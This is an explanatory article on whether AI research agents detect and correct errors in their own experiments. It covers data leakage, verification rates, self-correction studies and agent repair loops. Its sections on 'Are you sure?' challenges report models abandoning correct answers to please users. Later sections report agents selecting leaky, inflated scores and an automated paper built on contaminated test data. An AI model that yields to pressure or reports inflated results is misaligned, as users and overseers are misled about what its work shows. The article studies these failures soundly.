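# Whether language models catch errors in their own experimental work

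## How a research agent checks its own work, and where a check can fail

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it write code, execute it, read the output and write a report. Machine-learning researchers now give these agents whole experiments to run. Anyone who relies on the report without repeating the experiment also relies on the agent having noticed its own mistakes.

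Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and itself decides what to do next within that stage. This includes a system that only runs experiments and one that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript, but not a chatbot whose user directs every step. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish chatbots, which answer questions, from agentic tools, which can run commands and change files on the user's behalf.

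The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, the scaffold, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output, stores notes from earlier steps, retries failed calls and applies the rules for stopping. The code, logs, data files and outputs that remain afterwards make up the run record. Outsiders often get only part of it. Among 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or the seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that a second run repeats them.)

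The amount of work agents do this way is growing fast. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, with no human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure capability alone. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Nobody can reread that much work line by line, and failed tasks are not marked as failures, so the first candidate for finding them is the agent that did the work.

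### One experiment, from plan to claim

Suppose a user gives an agent 1,000 labelled photographs, 900 of healthy leaves and 100 of diseased ones, and asks for a program that can tell the two apart. The program will be a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories.

The agent plans to train the classifier on four fifths of the photographs, hold back the rest as a test set, and report the share of test photographs that the classifier labels correctly. It holds some back because a score on the training photographs would measure how well the classifier memorized them, and the user wants to know how well it labels leaves that are not in those photographs.

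Next, the agent writes the code. Only 10% of the leaves in this collection are diseased, so a classifier that labeled every leaf "healthy" would be 90% accurate but useless. The agent uses a common remedy called oversampling. It makes eight extra copies of each diseased photograph, rotating each copy by a few degrees, which brings the collection to 900 healthy and 900 diseased images. The script then shuffles all 1,800, puts 1,440 into the training set and 360 into the test set, and starts training.

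The script mistakenly copied photographs before splitting the data, so versions of the same photograph ended up in both the training and test sets. A diseased image in the test set would have no other version in the training set only if all eight other versions also landed in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.2 to the eighth power, or roughly three in a million, so in effect the whole diseased half of the test set is contaminated.

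The agent runs the script, which has a silent error: it finishes without an error message but prints a plausible, wrong result. The size of the error depends on how well the classifier really performs. If it recognises 90% of unfamiliar healthy leaves and 60% of unfamiliar diseased ones, its accuracy on a fresh test set with equal numbers of each would be (0.90 + 0.60) / 2, or 75%. On the contaminated test set, it gets the diseased half right from memory, so its measured accuracy would be (0.90 + 1.00) / 2, or 95%. The agent reads 95% in the output and writes that the classifier detects leaf disease with 95% accuracy.

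Human researchers often make the same mistake, which is a form of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the thing to be predicted, caused by how someone collected, sampled or processed the data. They give oversampling before the split as an example. They gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that together reported errors in 329 papers, and they treat that number as a lower bound because most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a group of papers on the risk of premature birth in which oversampling before the split exaggerated the results.

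Standard benchmarks have had this problem too. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) found that 891 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images, had a duplicate or close variant in the training set. ResNet-110, an image classifier, mislabelled 2.9% of those 891 images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set.

### Five steps from an error to a corrected report

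Catching an error in the leaf experiment takes five steps. The agent has to start a check, detect that something is wrong, locate the fault, repair it, and change what the report claims. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeeded.

An agent whose classifier scores 95% has little reason to start checking its work, because the user wanted a good classifier and the script finished without errors. A scaffold can require a check by keeping the task open until the agent has run some test, so whether the agent checks its work depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model.

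Detecting this fault is harder, because many reasonable checks cannot reveal it. Rerunning the script gives about 95% again. Comparing file names finds no overlap if the copies received new names, and comparing the images pixel by pixel finds none because the agent rotated each copy. A pixel comparison would also miss the overlap between test and training images in CIFAR-10, the sister collection of CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler found 286 test images there with a counterpart in the training set, none of them an exact duplicate. They trained a small network, used its internal representation to find the most similar training image for each test image, and inspected the candidates by eye, because a similarity cut-off alone would have flagged many false matches.

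If the agent concludes that 95% is too high, it still has to find out why. It might attribute the score to an oversized network and train a smaller one. Accuracy could then fall to 91% and look more believable, with the copies still in place. Finding a mistake and fixing one are different abilities, and Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They first asked models to find a logical mistake, then, in another experiment, gave them its location and asked for a correction.

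The agent can repair the leaf classifier's data by splitting the photographs first and then copying only those in the training set. But if it then loads the classifier it saved from the first run, the score stays too high, because that classifier has already memorised many of the photographs now in the test set. Only another check after the repair would expose this error.

The report still has to be corrected, because it is a separate file that does not change when the code does. The old figure may survive in a summary or a table after the agent has corrected it elsewhere. Replacing the number may also not be enough. After a proper repair, the test set holds about 180 healthy and 20 diseased photographs, and the classifier gets 162 and 12 of them right. Its accuracy is therefore 174 out of 200, or 87%, which is worse than the 90% it would get by answering "healthy" every time. A report that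 replaced "95%" with "87%" would be accurate but would still mislead its reader, so it should say that the classifier misses four in ten diseased leaves.

How much of a claim must be withdrawn after an error is found varies. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in both CIFAR test sets and retested six classifiers. ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 rose from 26.05% to 29.24%, but the ranking of the six on that dataset stayed the same, so a paper claiming only that one design beat another would have kept its conclusion. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex models outperform logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once they removed the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better. They add that nobody could have caught those errors by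 reading the papers. This is a strong reason to keep the run record.

For an experiment that is in fact wrong, the chance of getting through the whole route is a product:

P(report corrected) = P(start) × P(detect, given start) × P(locate, given detect) × P(repair, given locate) × P(change claim, given repair)

An agent that succeeded 90% of the time at each of the five steps would correct its report in about 59% of cases (0.9^5). This calculation leaves out cases where an agent skips a step. An agent that rewrites its script from scratch may remove a fault it never located. An agent that detects a fault but cannot repair it may still withdraw the claim, which protects the reader but doesn't fix the experiment.

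### Verification, correction and feedback

Researchers use several overlapping terms for parts of this sequence. One is self-verification, which Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* as an agent's process of deciding whether its current solution satisfies the task or needs revision, often by running tests or inspecting the files it produced.

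Self-correction is an agent changing its own work after such a check. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use the term for any method in which a language model refines a model's response while the model is in use, with or without outside tools. They describe three common stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. These stages suit a model answering a mathematics question, where the response and the claim are the same text. In an experiment, the agent can refine the code and leave the claim unchanged, which is why the extra step is needed.

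How well a check works depends largely on where the feedback comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to fix its first answer using only its own capabilities. External feedback is information that the model did not produce by itself, such as an error message, a test result or a person's comment. An agent that rereads the leaf script and reasons about the order of its lines is attempting intrinsic self-correction. If it runs a program that counts matching photographs across the two sets, the count is external feedback, even though the agent wrote the program, because the computer produced the count.

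External feedback helps only if it tests the right thing. The comparison of file names was also external feedback, but it was worthless because it tested the wrong thing. Kamoi and colleagues separate oracle information, such as the correct answer to the problem, from other feedback. They regard self-correction that depends on it as unrealistic, since nobody has the answer in real use. For the leaf classifier, the oracle information would be its true accuracy on new leaves, which the experiment was supposed to find out.

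### Scoring a check against the truth

To judge a check, we need to know whether each piece of work was correct and what the agent's check found. Luo and colleagues arrange the possible combinations in a grid. The numbers here are invented, for an agent that ran 100 experiments and got 40 wrong.

| | Check fails the work | Check passes the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is wrong (40)** | Detected error: 30 | Missed error: 10 |
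| **Work is correct (60)** | False alarm: 6 | Correct pass: 54 |

The contaminated leaf experiment, if the agent had compared only file names, would belong among the missed errors. Four rates follow from the grid.

- The detection rate is the share of wrong work that the check fails, P(fail | wrong). Here it is 30/40, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the check fails, P(fail | correct). Here it is 6/60, or 10%.
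- Pass reliability is the share of passed work that is in fact correct, P(correct | pass). Here it is 54/64, or about 84%.
- The repair rate is the share of correctly detected errors that end in a correct solution, P(correct at the end | wrong at first, fail). If the agent fixes 15 of its 30 detected errors, it is 50%.

People easily confuse the detection rate with pass reliability, because both seem to answer the question of how good the check is. The detection rate starts from the wrong experiments and asks how many the check stopped. Pass reliability starts from a pass, which is all that a reader of the report usually sees, and asks how far to trust it. It depends heavily on how often the agent errs in the first place. Write w for the share of work that is wrong, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

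pass reliability = (1 − w)(1 − f) / [(1 − w)(1 − f) + w(1 − d)]

Suppose the same agent runs harder experiments, so that 80 in 100 are wrong, while d and f stay the same. The check now misses 20 errors and correctly passes 18 experiments, so pass reliability drops to 18/38, or about 47%. An experiment that passes is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the check itself is no worse.

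Quoting any one of these rates alone can mislead. A check that failed every experiment would have a perfect detection rate but would also raise a false alarm on every correct experiment. False alarms waste time, and an agent that believes one may "repair" a sound experiment and break it. In the example with 40 wrong experiments, if no false alarm does such damage, 25 remain wrong at the end: 10 that the check missed and 15 that the agent detected but could not fix. The agent has evidence that something is wrong with those 15 and could report it. None of the four rates measures whether it does, because they all describe the experiments rather than what the agent claims about them.

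Some checks crash or run out of time and return no verdict. Luo and colleagues record these as unresolved in a third column. They judge the work at the first point where the agent has a complete solution. They rerun the agent's recorded commands up to that point on a fresh system, then apply the task's official test to see whether the solution was correct. Most real experiments have no official test. For the leaf classifier, the nearest substitute would be new photographs of plants that appear nowhere in the original thousand.

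## Correcting one's own reasoning without outside feedback

An agent that has no official test for its experiment can still reread what it wrote, which requires no new data and no second person. Researchers have studied this kind of check mostly on questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, where they can count how many wrong answers a second look corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

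The standard procedure uses separate prompts to have the model answer a question, criticise its answer and then write a new one. This is intrinsic self-correction because the model receives no outside feedback.

### The early hope

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had models criticize and revise their own output up to four times. It tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4) on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. The share of GPT-4's chat replies that evaluators preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its mathematics score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

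The criticism step explains the poor result in mathematics. ChatGPT said everything looked good on 94% of the problems, although only about 75% of its answers were right. It criticized only the other 6%, so it could have caught at most about 24% of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent a memory of its mistakes. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a note on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. It solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The method also added 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. But the agent had external feedback in both cases. It could run tests on its programs, and on HotpotQA the software compared each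 answer with the true one and showed the agent whether it had failed.

### Taking away the true answers

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated self-correction experiments with and without the true answers. They used HotpotQA, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered random samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

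"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" first used the true answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so that the model revised only its wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, and from 49% to 59% for GPT-4 on HotpotQA. The paper then removed the true answers, so the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep their answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

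| Model | Task | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
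| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

A rule that stops revision once an answer matches the true one can produce most of a gain in accuracy by itself. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program kept all of GPT-3.5's right answers and, for each wrong one, guessed at random among the options not yet tried. Allowing up to two guesses per question would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning.

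When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to GSM8K problems without outside feedback, it kept its first answer on 74.7% of them. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends on yogurt in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When it was then prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake and gave a wrong final answer.

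That prompt implies that there is a problem to find, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. None raised accuracy on either task, but with the mildest wording, GPT-4-Turbo scored only one question in 200 lower on each task after revising its answers.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found that earlier work had made an unfair comparison. Self-correction calls the model several times, so it should be compared with other methods that use as many calls. Self-consistency is a simpler one, which asks the same question repeatedly and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time, and a majority vote over nine answers was right 88.2% of the time. A debate in which three copies of the model criticised one another also used nine answers, but reached only 83.0%.

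Some of *Self-Refine*'s gains came from an unclear first prompt. One of its tasks was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the requirement to use all of them was clear only in the feedback step. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

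Tyen and colleagues tested the ability to find errors separately from the ability to fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle that needed no expertise, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

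Models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.9%. It was checking another model's work, so this score does not show whether models have more trouble finding their own errors. Having the models check each step separately, with written reasoning, did not solve the problem. It considerably lowered accuracy on solutions with no mistake, perhaps because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

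In the test of fixing mistakes, PaLM 2 received the true location of each mistake, rewrote that step and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right answers wrong. Rewriting from a randomly chosen step also corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, so some errors disappear when the model tries again, even if the mistake hasn't been located.

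In a 2024 survey of the field, Kamoi and colleagues reached the same diagnosis: models could use reliable feedback but could not produce it about their own work. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They did find three conditions under which self-correction worked:

- Checking is much easier than answering. A list of politicians born in New York, for example, breaks down into separate claims that the model can check one by one.
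- A reliable outside source, such as a program that runs the code, supplies the feedback.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise, often on more than 100,000 examples.

### Giving up a right answer when challenged

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had a simulated user express doubt about a model's answer instead of asking for criticism. Across ten models and seven classification tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The drop depended strongly on the wording. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points when the user asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 points when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?"

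Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because about 88% of its first answers were right, so it changed more right answers than wrong ones overall.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, puts this trade-off into a formula. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision turns right, and H the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Then

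change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Suppose a model starts with accuracy A, and revision corrects a fraction R of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction H of its right ones. Revision then raises accuracy only if R/H is greater than A/(1 − A), so a more accurate model has to revise more carefully. A model that is right half the time gains whenever R exceeds H, but one that is right 90% of the time needs R to be more than nine times H. Tyen and colleagues report an R of 43.9% and an H of 6.7% on an object-tracking puzzle. At those rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

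### Retests in 2026

All the experiments above used models that developers replaced long ago. Newer results are more mixed, and the general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, yes-or-no reading questions, and problems about cause and correlation. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on the reading questions but only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The largest gains came with new errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but revision spoiled 19% of the answers it had first got right. Such a low starting score suggests a poor first attempt, so part of the gain may reflect the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in *Self-Refine*'s prompts.

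Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a much stronger model on that test, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 correct ones to incorrect. Zhang also compared five ways of asking models to revise their answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy across 11 models, and the neutral wording lowered it the least.

The most favourable evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which uses tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. The easiest to check is SAT, in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. The other tasks here are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last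 Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after revision.

| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
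| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first two columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.)

On SAT, every model improved after revising, and none turned more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of the answers and introduced errors in 9.3%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over the same number of answers, so their results show that a second pass can help, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

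Some newer models still abandon right answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and then replied "Are you sure?" OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 169 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132, but it dropped to 49 when the reply was "You are wrong!"

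GPT-5.2's results were quite different in another experiment. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine models factual multiple-choice questions and challenged each right answer eight times. GPT-5.2 kept 500 of its 576 right answers through all eight rounds, while Claude 4.5 kept 317 of 664. The two experiments used different kinds of questions, which may explain why GPT-5.2's results differed. A model's "flip rate" therefore means little unless the task is specified. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much smaller effects when the challenge is only "Are you sure?", with models changing 4% to 11% of their answers.

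This bears on how to word a scaffold's requests for a research agent to check its work. An automatic "Are you sure?" after every experiment may change the agent's conclusion even though it adds no information about the experiment.

### Why a weaker model corrected more of its errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the wrong step and correcting it. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then ran separate tests on only the wrong solutions to see whether the model judged its solution wrong, whether it could correct it when asked to check, and whether it did better with a hint about where the error was.

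| Model | Accuracy at first | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

DeepSeek, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper mistakes. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning about it incorrectly, which checking the arithmetic does not fix.

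A simpler explanation involves no self-checking. A weak model might always solve 50 out of 100 problems, solve another 40 half the time, and never solve the last 10. It would make about 30 errors, and a fresh attempt would fix about 10 of them, or a third. A strong model might always solve 90, solve 4 half the time, and never solve the last 6. It would make about 8 errors, and a fresh attempt would fix only 1. As a model improves, its occasional mistakes disappear first, and most of the remaining ones are mistakes it makes every time.

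The evidence for the pattern is weak. DeepSeek's rate is based on five corrections out of 30, and its 95% confidence interval (6% to 35%) includes the rates of both other models. Two of the three models were already old in January 2026.

Claude corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected, presumably because it often just solved the problem again when asked to check and correct. Li's hints made two of the models worse, which seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues, but those hints came from the models themselves, while Tyen and colleagues supplied the true error locations. A wrong location can lead a model to change a step that was correct.

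Li also reports that up to three rounds of checking and solving again corrected 68% of GPT-3.5's errors and 61% of Claude's. The test included only wrong solutions, so the models had no right answers to change to wrong ones, which a stopping rule based on the true answers would also prevent. We therefore cannot tell from these rates whether three rounds would raise accuracy overall.

### Would a model that could see the error have made it?

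Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right answer to begin with. Their question suggests an argument that a model cannot recognise its own errors. The model that checks the answer is the same one that gave it, and it has the same information. If it had the knowledge or skill needed to recognise the error, it would have used it the first time and avoided the error.

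One weakness is that checking an answer may take less skill than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is hard, but checking that 83 × 97 works is easy. The SAT results fit this, and so does *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), in which models could use an easy check but often failed to carry out a long one. A user pressed the models to accept wrong answers to logic puzzles. With their extended reasoning switched off, they gave in 6.4% of the time when a single clue was enough to refute the wrong answer, and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

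Another weakness in the argument is that a model can fail at a problem it has the skills to solve. Software usually picks each word at random from the model's weighted options, and one unlucky choice early in a calculation can ruin the rest. In the voting experiment, a vote among nine answers from the same model to the same prompt raised accuracy by more than 11 points, so the model must often have been able to solve problems that it got wrong on a single try. A vote or a fresh attempt can raise accuracy without the model seeing what went wrong, so a rise after "self-correction" is weak evidence that the model recognised its error.

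The case for outside feedback is much stronger when a model makes the same mistake reliably. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 wrong trivia answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had repeated when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%. In a related test on several small models, a retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors, while one without the answer corrected at most 12% under the main scoring method.

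Both kinds of error can occur in the leaf experiment. A model may write the lines in the wrong order even if it has learned that copied photographs must stay on one side of the split, and it has a fair chance of noticing this when it rereads the script. If it treats a rotated photograph as a new one, it will probably miss the error on every rereading and need outside evidence, such as a count of test photographs that have a near-copy in the training set.

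## Crashes and silent errors in experiment code

When a Python program crashes, it prints the type of error, the line where it stopped and usually a short explanation. The agent gets this external feedback without having suspected a problem or planned a check. A crash completes two of the five steps to a corrected report, starting the check and detecting an error, and it helps with a third, locating the fault. After a silent error, the agent gets only a number, which looks just like a correct one.

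A program does not always crash at the faulty line. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of agents that analyse data, reports that the visible error is often a symptom of a mistake made several steps earlier. Even so, a crash gives the agent evidence that there is an error to look for.

### A crash whose repair creates a silent error

Suppose an agent has 10,000 measurements for each of 200 patients, and a label for each patient, ill or healthy. It wants to pick the 25 measurements most closely related to the illness and train a classifier on those. To make the effect of a mistake easy to see, let all the measurements and labels be random, so that no classifier can be expected to get more than 50% of new patients right. The agent's first attempt is:

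```python
# X: 200 rows, 10,000 random columns.  y: 200 random labels.
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, random_state=42)
X_small = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(X_train, y_train)
model = HistGradientBoostingClassifier(random_state=1).fit(X_small, y_train)
model.predict(X_test)      # crashes
```

The agent split the data first, which is right, but it cut only the training rows down to 25 columns. The program stops at the last line because the classifier expects 25 columns and the test rows still have 10,000. The proper repair is to pick out the same 25 columns from the test rows. But moving the selection above the split also stops the crash, because both parts then have 25 columns:

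```python
X_small = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(X, y)      # uses all 200 rows
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_small, y, random_state=42)
model = HistGradientBoostingClassifier(random_state=1).fit(X_train, y_train)
accuracy_score(y_test, model.predict(X_test))        # 0.76
```

This second version comes from *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. It runs without an error message and reports 76% accuracy on random labels. In a similar exercise, Inria's *Solution for Exercise 01* selected the columns using only the training data and got 52% accuracy.

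The extra accuracy comes from chance correlations between the columns and the labels. With 200 patients, a random column typically has a correlation of about 1/√200, or 0.07, with random labels. But among 10,000 columns, the best 25 will have correlations above 0.2 by chance. The faulty script selected these columns using all 200 labels, including those of the 50 test patients, so the correlations hold in the test set too. If it had used only the 150 training patients, the selected columns would have predicted the other 50 labels no better than chance.

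Most leaks are smaller than this. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 pairs of experiments on eight datasets. Both experiments in a pair used the same split and kind of model, but only one had a leak. The table gives the average change in AUC in percentage points. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| What the script did wrong | Change in AUC |
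|---|---|
| Averaged the labels in each category before the split | +2.42 |
| Selected columns before the split | +1.93 |
| Put copies of a fifth of the test rows in the training set | +1.52 |
| Filled in missing values before the split | −0.11 |
| Rescaled the columns before the split | −0.01 |

The last two break the same rule as the others but did almost no harm because they don't use the labels. For the first two, Sharma deliberately added useless columns to the data, so the figures are not estimates for ordinary projects. They do show that a leak can produce an unremarkable score, and an agent that sees its classifier improve by two points will probably take the gain for progress.

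### What triggers a repair

In Sakana AI's system for automating research, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), a coding assistant called Aider plans a list of experiments and runs them in order. If a run fails or takes too long, the system reports the problem to Aider, which changes the code and tries again, up to four times. If the run finishes, Aider receives the results and writes notes on them in the style of a lab journal. It can then plan the next experiment, for up to five rounds.

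A wrong result does not trigger a repair in this loop. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test of the system, describes an experiment meant to compare results with a setting at 2, 3, 4 and 5. The code kept the setting at 2 throughout, which made the comparison meaningless, and the system did not detect the error.

The AI Scientist-v2 (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single line of attempts with a tree, in which each node is one attempt with its code and results. If the code stops with an error, the system marks the node "buggy". If the code finishes, the system draws plots, and a model that can read images checks them for faults such as missing legends or misleading presentation. If it flags a plot, the node is also marked buggy. The system then chooses which nodes to develop, and tries to debug the buggy ones using the stored error messages and improve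 the performance of the rest.

The plot inspection checks for more than crashes, but a plot can be clear even when the score it shows is contaminated. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop in 2025. When Yamada and colleagues examined its code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The overlap made the reported accuracies unreliable, though it did not produce a false success, because the paper's main finding was that its method did not help.

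Other systems use similarly narrow definitions of a bug. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), code counts as "Non-Buggy" once it has produced a result file. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), code that fails to run goes back for another attempt. If the code runs, the system extracts the facts from its output and then moves to a reflection step. Catching a silent error in that system depends on the model's own judgement of the output.

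Agents can also read too much into a crash. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with such agents, describes one that concluded its method "doesn't scale" after its code ran out of memory. The code was building a huge matrix that it did not need. Once the agent replaced the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. If the agent had abandoned the method after the crash, it would have reported a false negative result.

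### Choosing the highest score

A system that runs many attempts usually chooses among them by score. In *ScientistTwo*, a Google system described by Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), a critic keeps an idea if it consistently beats the baseline, discards it if it does much worse, and sends it back for tuning if it falls in between. An error that lowers the score therefore leads to more work on the code or to the loss of the idea, while one that raises the score helps the idea through. ScientistTwo has later chances to find an error that raised the score, because it removes parts of the method to see which produce the gain and runs a simulated peer review.

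The effect of selection grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a probability p of containing a score-raising error, and that this error adds more than the differences between sound attempts. The best-scoring attempt among n is then wrong whenever at least one of them is:

P(winner is wrong) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, the best result is wrong 10% of the time with one attempt, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty, even though the agent is no more careless on any single attempt.

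Comparing against a baseline gives some protection, since a leak in shared code raises both scores, but it may not raise them equally. In Sharma's experiments, copied test rows added 2.55 points to the scores of random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and 0.65 points to those of logistic regression. If the two methods were equally good, a contaminated comparison would show the forest ahead by almost two points.

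*LeakBench* (2026) tested for this kind of selection with medical records, where some variables reveal information that a doctor would not have at the time of the prediction. A simple program that added whichever variable most improved the validation score picked the leaking ones. All four language models tested did too, both under neutral instructions and when told to aim for accuracy. On real data from several hospitals, one of the four, Qwen2.5-14B, which is small and now old, wrote a predictive model that appeared to score 0.28 on a measure of how well it finds rare cases, but scored 0.14 without the leak.

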